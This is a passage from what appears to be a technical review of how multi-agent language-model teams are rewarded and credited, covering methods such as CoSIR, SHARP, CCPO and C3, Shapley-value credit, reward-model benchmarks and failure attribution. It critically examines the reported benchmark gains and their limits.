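| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
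| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

The CoSIR results are better evidence against the shared reward than the MarsRL results, because they include a shared-reward control. CoSIR beat the control by about 3 points with all three models. But the control received much less feedback. It learned from one score per discussion, while CoSIR graded 16 versions of each message and rewarded correct addition in the private answers. Some of the lead could come from the extra feedback rather than dividing credit among agents.

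The agents' behaviour changed less than the scores might suggest. In conversations from three of the tasks, the share in which an agent ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% before training to 22.8% after. The share in which an agent withheld information barely changed, from 18.5% to 18.7%, although the reward for sharing should discourage this.

### A correction bonus for the whole team

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MRC-MMAgent*, take the opposite view of separate rewards. Their agents answer questions about images with the help of web search. A solver proposes an answer, an inspector accepts it or sends it back, and the solver tries again if necessary. Every role receives the same reward, but that reward depends on more than the final answer:

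R = 0.7 · (final answer correct) + 0.1 · (format valid) + 0.2 · (correction score)

The correction score is 1 if the inspector accepts a right answer, or if it rejects a wrong answer and the solver then repairs it. Rejecting a wrong answer that stays wrong scores 0.5. Wrongly rejecting or accepting an answer scores 0. With a valid format, the totals are:

| First answer | Inspector | Final answer | Without correction score | With correction score |
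|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Right | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Right | Rejects | Right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right | Rejects | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Right | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The second row is the case from MarsRL. A false report now carries a penalty of 0.2, but the solver is penalized too, even though its answer was right. In the third row, the solver's correct first answer earns almost no reward, so the mirror case remains. The reward is also the same whether the answer is right on the first attempt or the second.

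Wang and colleagues defend the common reward by arguing that the roles affect each other. A solver may find the right answer but gather such weak evidence that the inspector has good reason to doubt it. An inspector may correctly reject an answer but explain the problem too vaguely for the solver to fix it. Grading the roles separately would miss both failures.

In support, they report that training rewards and the number of tool calls fell when each run updated only the role responsible for the outcome. But that version still applied the whole team's advantage to that role. It had no separate rewards like those in MarsRL, so the result doesn't show that separate rewards would fail.

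The correction score had a modest effect. Removing it lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 62.3% on one set of image questions and from 62.0% to 60.2% on another. In a separate test with a larger model, varying the score's weight between 0.1 and 0.3 changed accuracy by up to 1.6 points, almost as much as removing it had. Training the inspector had a clearer effect on its decisions. The trained inspector made the wrong decision 5.3% of the time, compared with 10.4% when only the solver was trained.

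### Tasks without a reference answer

All three methods rely on information that open-ended work rarely provides. MarsRL needs a reference answer, and every role's output must be something that can be checked against it. It has no reward for a Planner that writes "find both ticket counts, then compare the revenues", because a plan can't be checked against 410. The correction score of Wang and colleagues needs a grade for the answer both before and after inspection. For a team that writes a policy report, somebody would have to decide whether the first draft was good enough before the program could distinguish a useful objection from a needless one.

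CoSIR can reward messages that contain no answer, but only because the game reduces each message to ratings in a known table. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would require another way to value information when nobody knows the complete state. Their results suggest a partial solution, which is to train agents on tasks where a program can check the information and then use them on tasks where it can't. But a grader can still score the outcomes of all seven test tasks, so the results don't show how far the agents' habits carry over to work without a clear measure of success.

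## Measuring what each agent or message contributed

MarsRL and CoSIR can reward each agent separately because a program can check something about each agent's message. A more general approach needs only a grade for the team's final result. It compares that result with what the team would have produced if one message had been different or one agent had been absent. This works for plans and criticisms as well as answers. But each run produces only one result, so the alternative has to be predicted or obtained by running the team again.

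### Credit as a change in value

A PRM that estimates values already implies a credit for every message. This is V_t − V_(t−1), the change in value from before message t to after it, which Xi and colleagues call progress. Suppose the value of a ticket-problem transcript is 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after the Planner's message and 0.3 after the Solver's. The Verifier then delivers the right answer, so the final value is 1. The credits are +0.1, −0.3 and +0.7. They add up to 0.5, which is the final reward minus the starting value. This happens in every run, because each value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

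(V_1 − V_0) + (V_2 − V_1) + … + (R − V_(T−1)) = R − V_0

The credits add up to the correct total even when the values are wrong. If the PRM had overrated the plan at 0.9, the credits would be +0.4, −0.6 and +0.7, which still add up to 0.5. The individual credits are correct only if each value is correct for this team. With a PRM trained on a single author's continuations, the Solver would get a large negative credit for an error that the team's checker almost always repairs.

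Even with correct values, this credit only compares a message with the agent's usual work, because the value before the message is an average over everything that agent might write. A Verifier that repairs every mistake gets zero credit because the value before its message is already 1. Measuring what the Verifier is worth requires comparing the team with and without it.

### Leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value

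Let v(S) be the expected reward when only the agents in the set S take part, and let N be the full team. The simplest way to credit a whole agent is

leave-one-out credit of agent i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Suppose a solver alone succeeds 60% of the time, a checker alone 20%, and the two together 90%. With no agents, the success rate is 0. The solver's leave-one-out credit is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the checker's is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The credits add up to 1.0, but the team's success rate is only 0.9. Together the agents do 0.1 better than the sum of their separate results, and leave-one-out gives each agent that full 0.1.

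The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the total without counting anything twice. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time. Each agent's credit is the amount by which it raises the result when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. For n agents, this is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in it. In the example, the solver adds 0.6 if it joins first and 0.7 if it joins second, so its credit is 0.65. The checker adds 0.2 or 0.3, so its credit is 0.25. The two credits add up to 0.9.

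Leave-one-out can also give too little credit. If two identical solvers succeed 60% of the time, whether alone or together, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero. The Shapley value gives each 0.3.

The Shapley value takes a lot of computation. A team of 10 agents has 1,024 possible subsets, and each needs enough runs to estimate its success rate. Leave-one-out requires running only the full team and the 10 teams with one agent removed.

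### What it means to remove an agent

In a conversation, it isn't obvious what the team should look like without a given agent, because later agents may expect a message from it and earlier ones may have addressed it.

*SHARP*, a training method from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), removes an agent by hiding its reply. In the paper's experiments, a planner delegates web searches and calculations to workers. In one published example, the question is what share of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. A worker finds the figure, 92%, and the planner answers correctly. When SHARP hides the worker's reply, the planner notes in its reasoning that the tool's response was masked and answers 85% from memory.

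The worker gets full credit, but the comparison measures the effect of losing a reply that the planner had already requested. A planner that never had a browsing worker might have approached the question differently from the start.

A second example shows how this credit depends on the answer key. The question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reports that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that no formal parties existed yet, and the planner answers accordingly. When the worker's reply is masked, the planner answers "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents this worker as harmful, so the benchmark evidently accepts only "Democratic-Republican", and the worker's historically accurate report lowered the score.

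Some agents can't be removed to measure their contribution. Li and colleagues define no leave-one-out credit for the Solver in their two-agent team, because without the Solver there would be no answer to grade.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, have a more general objection to removal. An agent never normally sends an empty message, so removing its message gives the later agents an input they would not otherwise receive. The resulting credit measures the agent's presence rather than the quality of its message, and extra runs don't change that. They call the difference a bias, but leave-one-out is meant to measure the effect of the agent's presence, so it is a bias only if the goal is to credit a particular message. It also shifts the credit for every message the agent could have sent at that point by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

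One experiment removed the first agent of a three-agent team on 150 mathematics questions. On the 52 questions where that agent's message strongly influenced the final answer and some versions of it worked better than others, removal changed the success rate by an average of 0.20, up or down. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the agent's mean contribution was only +0.02. Part of the 0.20 must be sampling noise, because the success rate with the agent present comes from 16 runs per question. That alone would produce an average error of about 0.1 if the true rate were one half. Results did not detectably differ between an empty message and a neutral placeholder.

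### CCPO: comparing the team with a lone solver

Li and colleagues designed CCPO as a cheap form of leave-one-out for training their Thinker and Solver. For each question, the program takes these steps:

1. It runs the team four times.
2. It has the Solver answer the question four more times without the Thinker's notes.
3. It pairs each team run with a solo run and subtracts the solo reward from the team reward.
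4. It squeezes the differences into a fixed range and compares them within the group of four, as GRPO does. The result is the Thinker's advantage.

The Solver's reward mixes the team result with the solo result. The team result gets half the weight if the Thinker's average contribution has been zero so far, and more if it has been positive.

The theory in the paper compares this with using no baseline at all, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward. This makes the solo runs less useful to the Thinker than they appear. Suppose the team answers correctly in three of its four runs:

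| Team run | Result | Advantage with shared reward | CCPO, solo runs all right | CCPO, solo runs right, wrong, right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | +0.58 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 | Right | +0.58 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| 3 | Right | +0.58 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Wrong | −1.73 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

If the Solver always succeeds alone or always fails alone, subtracting its solo result changes every reward in the group by the same amount, so the comparison within the group cancels it out. If the solo results vary, they affect the advantages only through the random pairing of solo runs with team runs. In the last column, the notes behind a wrong answer score the same as the notes behind two right ones. The noise from this pairing should largely average out over many groups, but it doesn't help identify good notes. Any improvement from CCPO may therefore come mainly from the Solver's mixed reward,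 which the experiments don't test separately.

The gains Li and colleagues report for CCPO are small. With GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On the other mathematics benchmarks, it was ahead in 9 comparisons and behind in 5. On AMC23, a 40-question test, it gained 15 points with one model and lost 12.5 with another. With GSPO, a related training algorithm, CCPO led on MATH500 for one team and trailed for two.

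Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra solo runs. Li and colleagues advise caution about small differences and don't claim that CCPO is better for the same amount of computing.

They also removed the Thinker from three trained teams, which directly measures its leave-one-out credit. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4% with the smallest model, from 53.4% to 52.0% with a Llama model, and from 77.6% to 76.0% with a larger Qwen model. Even after training for collaboration, the Thinker's notes added less than 5 percentage points.

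### SHARP: leave-one-out credit with task and tool rewards

SHARP (Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy) gives the Shapley formula but describes it as requiring too much computation, so it uses leave-one-out as an approximation. With leave-one-out, two workers that find the same fact can both get zero credit, because removing either one still leaves the other's finding. The Shapley value would avoid this problem.

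The total reward has three parts:

reward = 0.9 · (final answer correct) + 0.9 · (marginal credit) + 0.1 · (share of valid tool calls)

A worker's marginal credit is the reward of the run minus the reward after masking that worker. The planner's is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. For a worker whose tool calls were all valid, the totals are:

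| Team's answer | Answer with the worker masked | Worker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1.9 |
| Right | Right | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Right | −0.8 |

The second row shows that SHARP reduces free-riding without eliminating it, because the worker still collects the shared reward.

One Qwen3-8B model played all the roles. The researchers trained it on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, and tested it on 200 others and on three benchmarks it hadn't trained on. The closest comparison is MATPO, an earlier method that trains a planner and workers with a shared reward:

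| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained planner and workers | 38.23 | 27.53 | 7.42 | 32.18 | 26.34 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

The abstract reports a 14.05% improvement over multi-agent baselines, which is a relative gain over the average of four baselines, including the untrained team. The gain over MATPO is 1.75 points. More than half of that comes from MuSiQue, where the lead of 3.76 points corresponds to about 8 of the 200 test questions.

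Computing credit for every worker raised training time per batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

After training with SHARP, 13.0% of worker calls had a positive credit and 4.4% had a negative one. The other 83% or so had zero credit because they made no difference to whether the answer was right. Some of these calls were redundant, while others belonged to runs that failed either way. A worker that finds a useful fact gets no credit if the planner then makes an unrelated mistake.

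### C3: replacing one message and rerunning the rest

The method in *The Trace Is the State*, called C3, replaces a message instead of removing it. It estimates the change in value from the start of this section without a learned scorer. At any point where an agent is about to write, the program does the following:

1. It restores the transcript up to that point.
2. It has the same agent write n alternative messages from the same input.
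3. It inserts each alternative in turn and lets the downstream agents finish the run c times.
4. It averages the final rewards for each alternative.
5. It subtracts the average result of the other alternatives.

Suppose a Planner writes four plans for the ticket problem, and the team finishes each plan four times. If the plans succeed 4, 3, 2 and 1 times, their success rates are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Each plan's credit is its success rate minus the average rate of the other three. The other three average 0.5 for the best plan, so its credit is +0.5. The remaining plans get +0.17, −0.17 and −0.5.

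The averages in step 4 are the soft labels developers use to train PRMs, with the team itself as the completer. C3 uses them directly as rewards, so they can't go out of date when the downstream agents change.

Chen and colleagues prove that these credits are unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the transcript contains everything that affects the rest of the run. This condition holds in their text-only mathematics teams because a fixed template builds every agent's input from the question and earlier messages. It fails if an agent edits a file or reads a changing website, unless the program also restores the file or page. A random component is acceptable if the program can draw it again from the same distribution.

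They trained a Reasoner and an Actor, both starting from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, and compared C3 with two other methods. MAPPO trains a critic, a separate model that predicts values. MAGRPO gives the run's final score to every message. Each method had eight complete runs per question. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH500:

| Longest message allowed | Before training | MAPPO | MAGRPO | C3 |
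|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | – | 69.3 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| 2,048 tokens | 88.5 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 89.5 |

C3's 8.3-point lead over MAGRPO in the first row is an average over five training runs and is far larger than the variation between them. With the longer limit, the lead shrinks to half a point, and the untrained model scores higher than any of the models trained with the short limit. Much of C3's advantage in the first row may therefore come from learning to fit a solution into 512 tokens. This is an inference, because the two settings also differ in training data and in how the models choose words.

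On the other benchmarks with the short limit, C3 scored 8.0% on AIME 2025 and MAGRPO scored 5.3%, a difference of less than one question. The two methods scored nearly the same on two easier tests. With the long limit, the average over four benchmarks rose from 63.0% before training to 64.2% with MAPPO and 65.3% with C3, but this comparison uses only one trained model per method. MAGRPO collapsed late in training, so the table shows an earlier version.

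### How cost and noise grow with the team

C3 used fewer tokens than the alternatives in these experiments. For each question, the Reasoner writes two plans and the Actor writes four solutions for each plan, for a total of 10 messages. Eight independent runs would take 16 messages. With the long limit, training used 120.0 million tokens with C3, 191.9 million with MAPPO and 213.6 million with MAGRPO. For a three-agent team, C3 used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO.

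Scoring every message separately in a longer conversation is much more expensive. In a chain of K messages, with n alternatives at each point and c continuations of each, the program has to generate

nK + nc · K(K − 1)/2

messages. With four alternatives and four continuations, this is 24 messages for a chain of two and 760 for a chain of ten. A single run of the longer chain takes only 10. The total grows roughly with the square of the length, because a longer chain has more messages to score and more downstream work after each one. Sharing continuations between scoring points would reduce the cost, as it did in the two-agent training.

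The credits can also become too noisy to use. Chen and colleagues derived the variance of the error in one credit as

σ² · n / ( c · (n − 1) )

where σ² is the variance of the reward between continuations of the same message. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, and the measured noise in six teams was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction. But the opening message may matter less when more agents follow it, and small real differences need more runs to detect.

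To measure this, Chen and colleagues split the four continuations of each opening message into two pairs and checked whether both pairs ranked the alternatives in the same order. The table gives their agreement as a rank correlation, and the typical size of the differences and errors as standard deviations, calculated from the published variances:

| Team | Messages | Real difference between alternatives | Error with four continuations | Rank correlation |
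|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner, Actor | 2 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Reasoner, Actor, Verifier | 3 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Reasoner and Actor, twice each | 4 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, Integrator | 4 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Chain of five agents | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Chain of ten agents | 10 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so its messages are all about equally good and their rankings are practically random. Under the paper's model of the noise, matching the reliability of the two-agent chain would take roughly 100 continuations in each half instead of 2. Reliability doesn't depend only on the number of messages, since the Reasoner and Actor taking two turns each gave a much more reliable ranking than the three-agent chain. Later messages in the long chains might be easier to rank, but Chen and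 colleagues tested only the first.

### Replay noise

C3 restores a conversation by giving its text back to the language model. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested whether that puts the model back in the same state. The KV cache values computed when the model reads the text differ slightly from those computed when it wrote the text, because rounding depends on how the software groups the calculations. These differences can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and can therefore change the rest of the text.

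The experiment measured the credit of single tokens in one model's solutions to GSM8K problems. At points where the model had nearly picked a different token, the program compared continuations of the chosen token with continuations of the runner-up. It did this three times with the same random seeds, twice from the saved internal state and once from the text alone. Matteson then counted how often the credit changed between positive, zero and negative.

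In the main test, repeating the measurement from the saved state changed the credit's sign in 15.1% of cases, while restoring from text changed it in 33.8%. Across six configurations, the rate of sign changes was 14 to 28 percentage points higher when restoring from text than when repeating from the saved state. Most changes were to or from zero. In the main test, credits flipped between positive and negative in 3.9% of cases when restored from text and 1.1% when repeated from the saved state. With software that always rounds the same way, both kinds of disagreement disappeared.

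This limits the claim of exactness only partly. The average error from restoring text was −0.011, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so there is no evidence that restoring text favours one token over another. C3 also draws its continuations at random, so a rounding difference that replaces one random continuation with another adds little to the existing noise. Matteson's fixed seeds made such changes visible, but the experiment did not cover whole messages or teams, so the size of these changes in C3 is unknown.

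The results matter more for a method that picks out individual "critical" steps from a few runs. When Matteson selected tokens with large credit, the set measured from the saved state overlapped with the set measured from text by only 34% to 90%, depending on the configuration. Repeated measurements from the saved state overlapped by 63% to 96%. Matteson develops a tool for saving model states and discloses this as a conflict of interest, but prefers the consistent-rounding software, which others built, as the remedy.

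In *The Trace Is the State*, "exact" therefore means correct on average, provided the program restores everything relevant. A credit estimated from four continuations is still rough, and for the first message in a ten-agent chain it is almost entirely noise.

### Learned scores compared with measured credit

Because C3 can measure what a message is worth, it can also test a model that tries to predict it. Of the three credit methods, only C3 comes with such a comparison. Chen and colleagues trained a critic to predict the success rate of a Reasoner's message in the two-agent team. It learned from 1,600 messages with four continuations each. They then had it rank four alternative messages at each of 100 new points, and compared its rankings with those from 16 fresh continuations per message:

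| Source of the ranking | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Critic | 0.29 |
| C3 with 4 continuations | 0.69 |
| A second set of 16 continuations | 0.73 |

The first two figures cover the 79 points where the reference and both methods produced a ranking. The last row shows how well two references agree with each other, which is the practical maximum, and C3 came close to it. The critic did better than chance but much worse than C3, and training it on up to four times as many runs didn't close the gap.

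The comparison favours C3 because C3 ran the team 16 times at every test point to get its ranking, while the critic had to predict the outcome from the text alone. A search program that has to rank candidates quickly would use a learned scorer mainly to avoid those runs.

The critic was also a small text encoder that read at most 1,024 tokens, not a PRM built on a large language model. A modest amount of team data wasn't enough for this model to rank plans well, but a PRM with 7 billion parameters might perform differently, whether trained on single-author solutions or on runs of this team. Having such PRMs rank the same messages would measure their error directly, without the search settings and candidate limits that complicate the results of Venkataramani and colleagues.

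## Judging tool-using runs and finding the agent at fault

Many multi-agent systems search the web, run code and read files, so their transcripts contain tool output and failed attempts as well as messages between agents. Scorers already have trouble with the long transcripts that a single agent with tools produces, so some of the difficulty of scoring teams doesn't come from having several agents. Logs of failed team runs help identify the difficulties that do, although researchers have mostly used them to test LLM judges rather than reward models.

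### Choosing between two runs by one agent

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of complete runs. Both runs in a pair have the same tools and user requests, and the scorer has to pick the better run. The pairs cover four situations: refusing a harmful request, recognising that no available tool helps, planning a complex task, and recovering from a tool error.

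Several models attempted each task many times, and these natural runs make up 70% of the collection. Another 22% are good runs in which a language model made small edits to the agent's text to introduce one fault. A program inserted faults by rule in the remaining 8%, for example by dropping a budget limit. Three LLM judges graded each run from 1 to 5, and the median became its score. Wang and colleagues paired high-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones, controlling for length and format. They kept a pair only if a separate judge, comparing the two runs directly, also preferred the higher-scoring one.

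Two people checked 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This doesn't measure how well they agreed with the judges' labels.

The table shows how often five of the 21 scorers chose correctly, as a percentage. Guessing would give 50%. The average covers seven groups of pairs, four of them about planning. Discriminative reward models score each run separately, while the others read both runs and write an explanation.

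| Scorer | Type | Average | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | LLM judge | 70.0 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | LLM judge | 68.5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Discriminative | 69.2 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Discriminative | 66.5 | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 |
| RRM-32B | Generative | 66.5 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 60.3 |

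Qwen-Plus has the highest average of all 21 models, and the best discriminative model is less than a point behind. GPT-5 averages higher than the small Skywork model only because of the safety refusal group, which has just 51 pairs. Without that group, Skywork averages 68.1% and GPT-5 65.8%.

Wang and colleagues also used several scorers to pick one of four runs on BFCL, a test of tool calling. A random pick scored 49.3%, the Skywork reward model's pick 52.1%, and the pick of Qwen-Plus, the LLM judge, 55.1%. A perfect selector would have scored 61.5%. Venkataramani and colleagues found the same order in teams, with the judge ahead of a small general reward model and both ahead of no guidance. But a single agent wrote every BFCL run, so a judge's lead over a reward model does not by itself show that reward models have trouble with multi-agent text.

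Some of the mistakes would matter in a team of agents too. Judges often preferred runs with unnecessary tool calls, gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged, and missed it when the user changed the request halfway through.

### Long runs and many turns

Accuracy is fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and falls sharply above 32,000, where several scorers do worse than chance. Judges decline most steeply, probably because they read two runs at once. But there can't be many pairs above 32,000 tokens. The longest single run has 29,622, so an input can exceed 32,000 only if it contains two long runs, and even in the group with the longest runs the average pair has about 13,000.

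Sorting the pairs by number of turns gives a different picture:

| Turns | LLM judges (%) | Discriminative reward models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 |

Judges do better on the runs with the most turns than on the shortest ones, while the discriminative models fall almost to chance. The rows also differ in task (the pairs about irrelevant tools average only 2.2 turns), so the table doesn't isolate the effect of length. Having many turns could still explain part of the reward models' trouble with large teams, but it can't explain much in the Debate system that Venkataramani and colleagues tested, where two agents write only six messages over three rounds.

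### Useful failures and silent errors

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, tested PRMs on a single agent that analyses data by writing and running code. The agent, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, solved each task several times, and a scorer picked one of the solutions. These are the percentages of correct answers on DABStep, a benchmark of 450 data-analysis questions:

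| Selection method | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | 33.1 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
| The agent's own model as scorer | 35.6 | 37.6 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.6 | 26.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| GenPRM-32B | 32.7 | 33.1 | 34.2 |
| DataPRM (4B) | 37.1 | 39.8 | 40.9 |

Venkataramani and colleagues used the PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to guide teams. With a single agent, it performs worse as the number of candidates grows, which suggests that it too often gives wrong solutions its highest scores. The 72-billion-parameter version also stays below the majority vote, so a larger model doesn't solve the problem. This is the clearest evidence that a mathematics PRM can fail on agents' work even when the transcript contains only one agent.

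Qiu and colleagues trace the failure to two kinds of step. In one example, the agent tries to read a "dataset" column, gets an error because the file has no such column, and learns from this how the file is organised. General PRMs tend to score such steps very low, even in runs that end correctly. In the other, the agent reports drawing a 5.5-kilometre zone around some planned roads on a map. The code runs without an error and saves the image, but the zone is missing. A PRM that reads only the text accepts the step.

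Their own model, DataPRM, can run code and query other models about images and documents before it scores a step. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0 to an error that the agent can't recover from, and 0.5 to a mistake that produces useful feedback. It receives its own verdicts on earlier steps. A language model labelled the training set of just over 7,000 examples. On 100 examples, those labels matched human judgements 86% of the time.

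DataPRM beat the majority vote on DABStep by 2.4 to 2.9 points, depending on the number of candidates. On the 78 tasks from a second benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, it tied with the vote at 4 candidates and led by one or two tasks at 8 and 16. It led the general PRMs by much more, but only part of that lead comes from running code. With 4 candidates, a variant that could only reason in text scored 33.8%, while one that could run code over several turns scored 36.7%. With 16 candidates, the two scored 38.9% and 39.8%. Checking a step by running code takes about 21,500 tokens, three times as many as GenPRM uses.

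The middle score of 0.5 could suit a team with a critic, because a wrong draft can lead to a useful objection. A checker with tools could also catch some errors the agents missed. But Qiu and colleagues tested neither idea in a team.

### Changing the model that writes the runs

A change of author also affects scorers when there is only one agent. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small model, Precog-RM, to predict whether a tool-using run will succeed. A fixed text encoder turns each action and each tool response into a list of numbers, and Precog-RM combines these into one point per run. It then compares a new run's point with the average point of a few successful runs and that of a few failed runs on the same task.

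The table shows how well it worked on new tasks when one model had written the training runs and another wrote the test runs. The figures are the probability that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Trained on runs by | Tested on DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested on Qwen3-80B | Tested on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.768 | 0.886 | 0.826 |
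| GPT-5-mini | 0.776 | 0.820 | 0.861 |

Scores drop by 0.04 to 0.10 when the runs come from a different model, which is noticeable but leaves a useful predictor. Training on runs by two models instead of one raised the average on an unfamiliar third model from 0.795 to 0.835. A scorer for mixed teams might also benefit from training on runs by several models. However, Precog-RM has an advantage over an ordinary reward model because it normally gets four successful and four failed runs of the same task it has to judge.

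### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution starts from a run that has already failed and asks which agent caused the failure, and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause by an imagined correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Step t is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0,

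where the later steps adjust to the correction. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts, and the agent that acted there is the responsible agent.

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. One is Magentic-One, a hand-built team with agents for browsing the web and reading files, and an algorithm designed the others. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and GPT-4o then tried to identify both in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error.

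Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, repeated these tests with newer models and added their own method. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method named the right agent and the exact step:

| Method | Model | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | – | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Whole log at once | GPT-4o | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Step by step | GPT-4o | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Repeated halving | GPT-4o | 40.5 | 13.6 |
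| Whole log at once | GLM-5.2 | 62.5 | 17.9 |
| Repeated halving | GLM-5.2 | 54.9 | 31.5 |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3 | 52.7 |

The first four rows give hand-built and algorithm-designed systems equal weight, while the GLM-5.2 rows pool all 184 runs, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable. Zhang and colleagues' headline results, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, come from different methods. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

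*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may speak many times in one run. The two measures can therefore differ, because blaming the right agent for the wrong message still counts as identifying the agent correctly.

DeFA first uses a language model to map which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces their effects through the map and asks the model to pick the decisive one. In one run, a browsing agent retrieves a ranking of films at step 12. At step 16, an assistant compares it with another ranking but leaves out *Demon Slayer*, and step 19 reports five films in common instead of six. The ranking from step 12 was correct and step 19 only reports the result, so DeFA picks step 16, as the annotators did.

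### Injected errors are easier to find

Who&When Pro, a successor dataset, labels failures using known causes instead of expert opinion. According to *ReCast* (2026), the developers injected one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only those that then failed. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 frameworks, some with one agent and some with several.

On 300 of the text runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step in 80.3% of cases. It identified the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs that counted towards that measure. Much of the improvement comes from the dataset, since the exact-step accuracy of GLM-5.2 reading the whole log at once also rose, from 17.9% to 69.7%.

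An injected error may stand out in a run that is otherwise sound, while a naturally failed run can contain several mistakes. The labels in Who&When Pro are also less open to dispute. Metadata in the records can also reveal where the developers injected the errors, and *BLADE* (2026), which tests another attribution method, removes it. An accuracy of 80% on injected errors therefore doesn't mean that a method would find 80% of the errors in a real team's logs.

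### Failures that lie between messages

Some team failures have no wrong step to find. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in system design, coordination and verification. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, note that it is based on 150 runs. Three of the failures in MAST are particularly hard for a scorer of single steps, as invented examples from the ticket problem show:

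| Failure | Example | What a step scorer has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld information | The Reader works out that "more" refers to total revenue but doesn't tell the Planner | A message that is correct as far as it goes |
| Ignored input | The Verifier objects to 550, and the Solver replies "25 × 22 = 550" | A correct multiplication |
| Early stopping | The run ends after "22 VIP tickets" | A correct count, and no text for the missing subtraction |

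The first two were common in the CoSIR agents' conversations, even after training. A PRM trained to judge correctness would accept every message in the table. A PRM that estimates value could in principle give the Reader's message a low score, if it had been trained on enough runs in which that team failed after similar omissions.

Of the three failures, only withholding information requires several agents, because one agent has to know something that another doesn't. A single agent can ignore a tool's result or give up too early, and Plan-RewardBench contains pairs with both faults, so research on single agents can help with those two.

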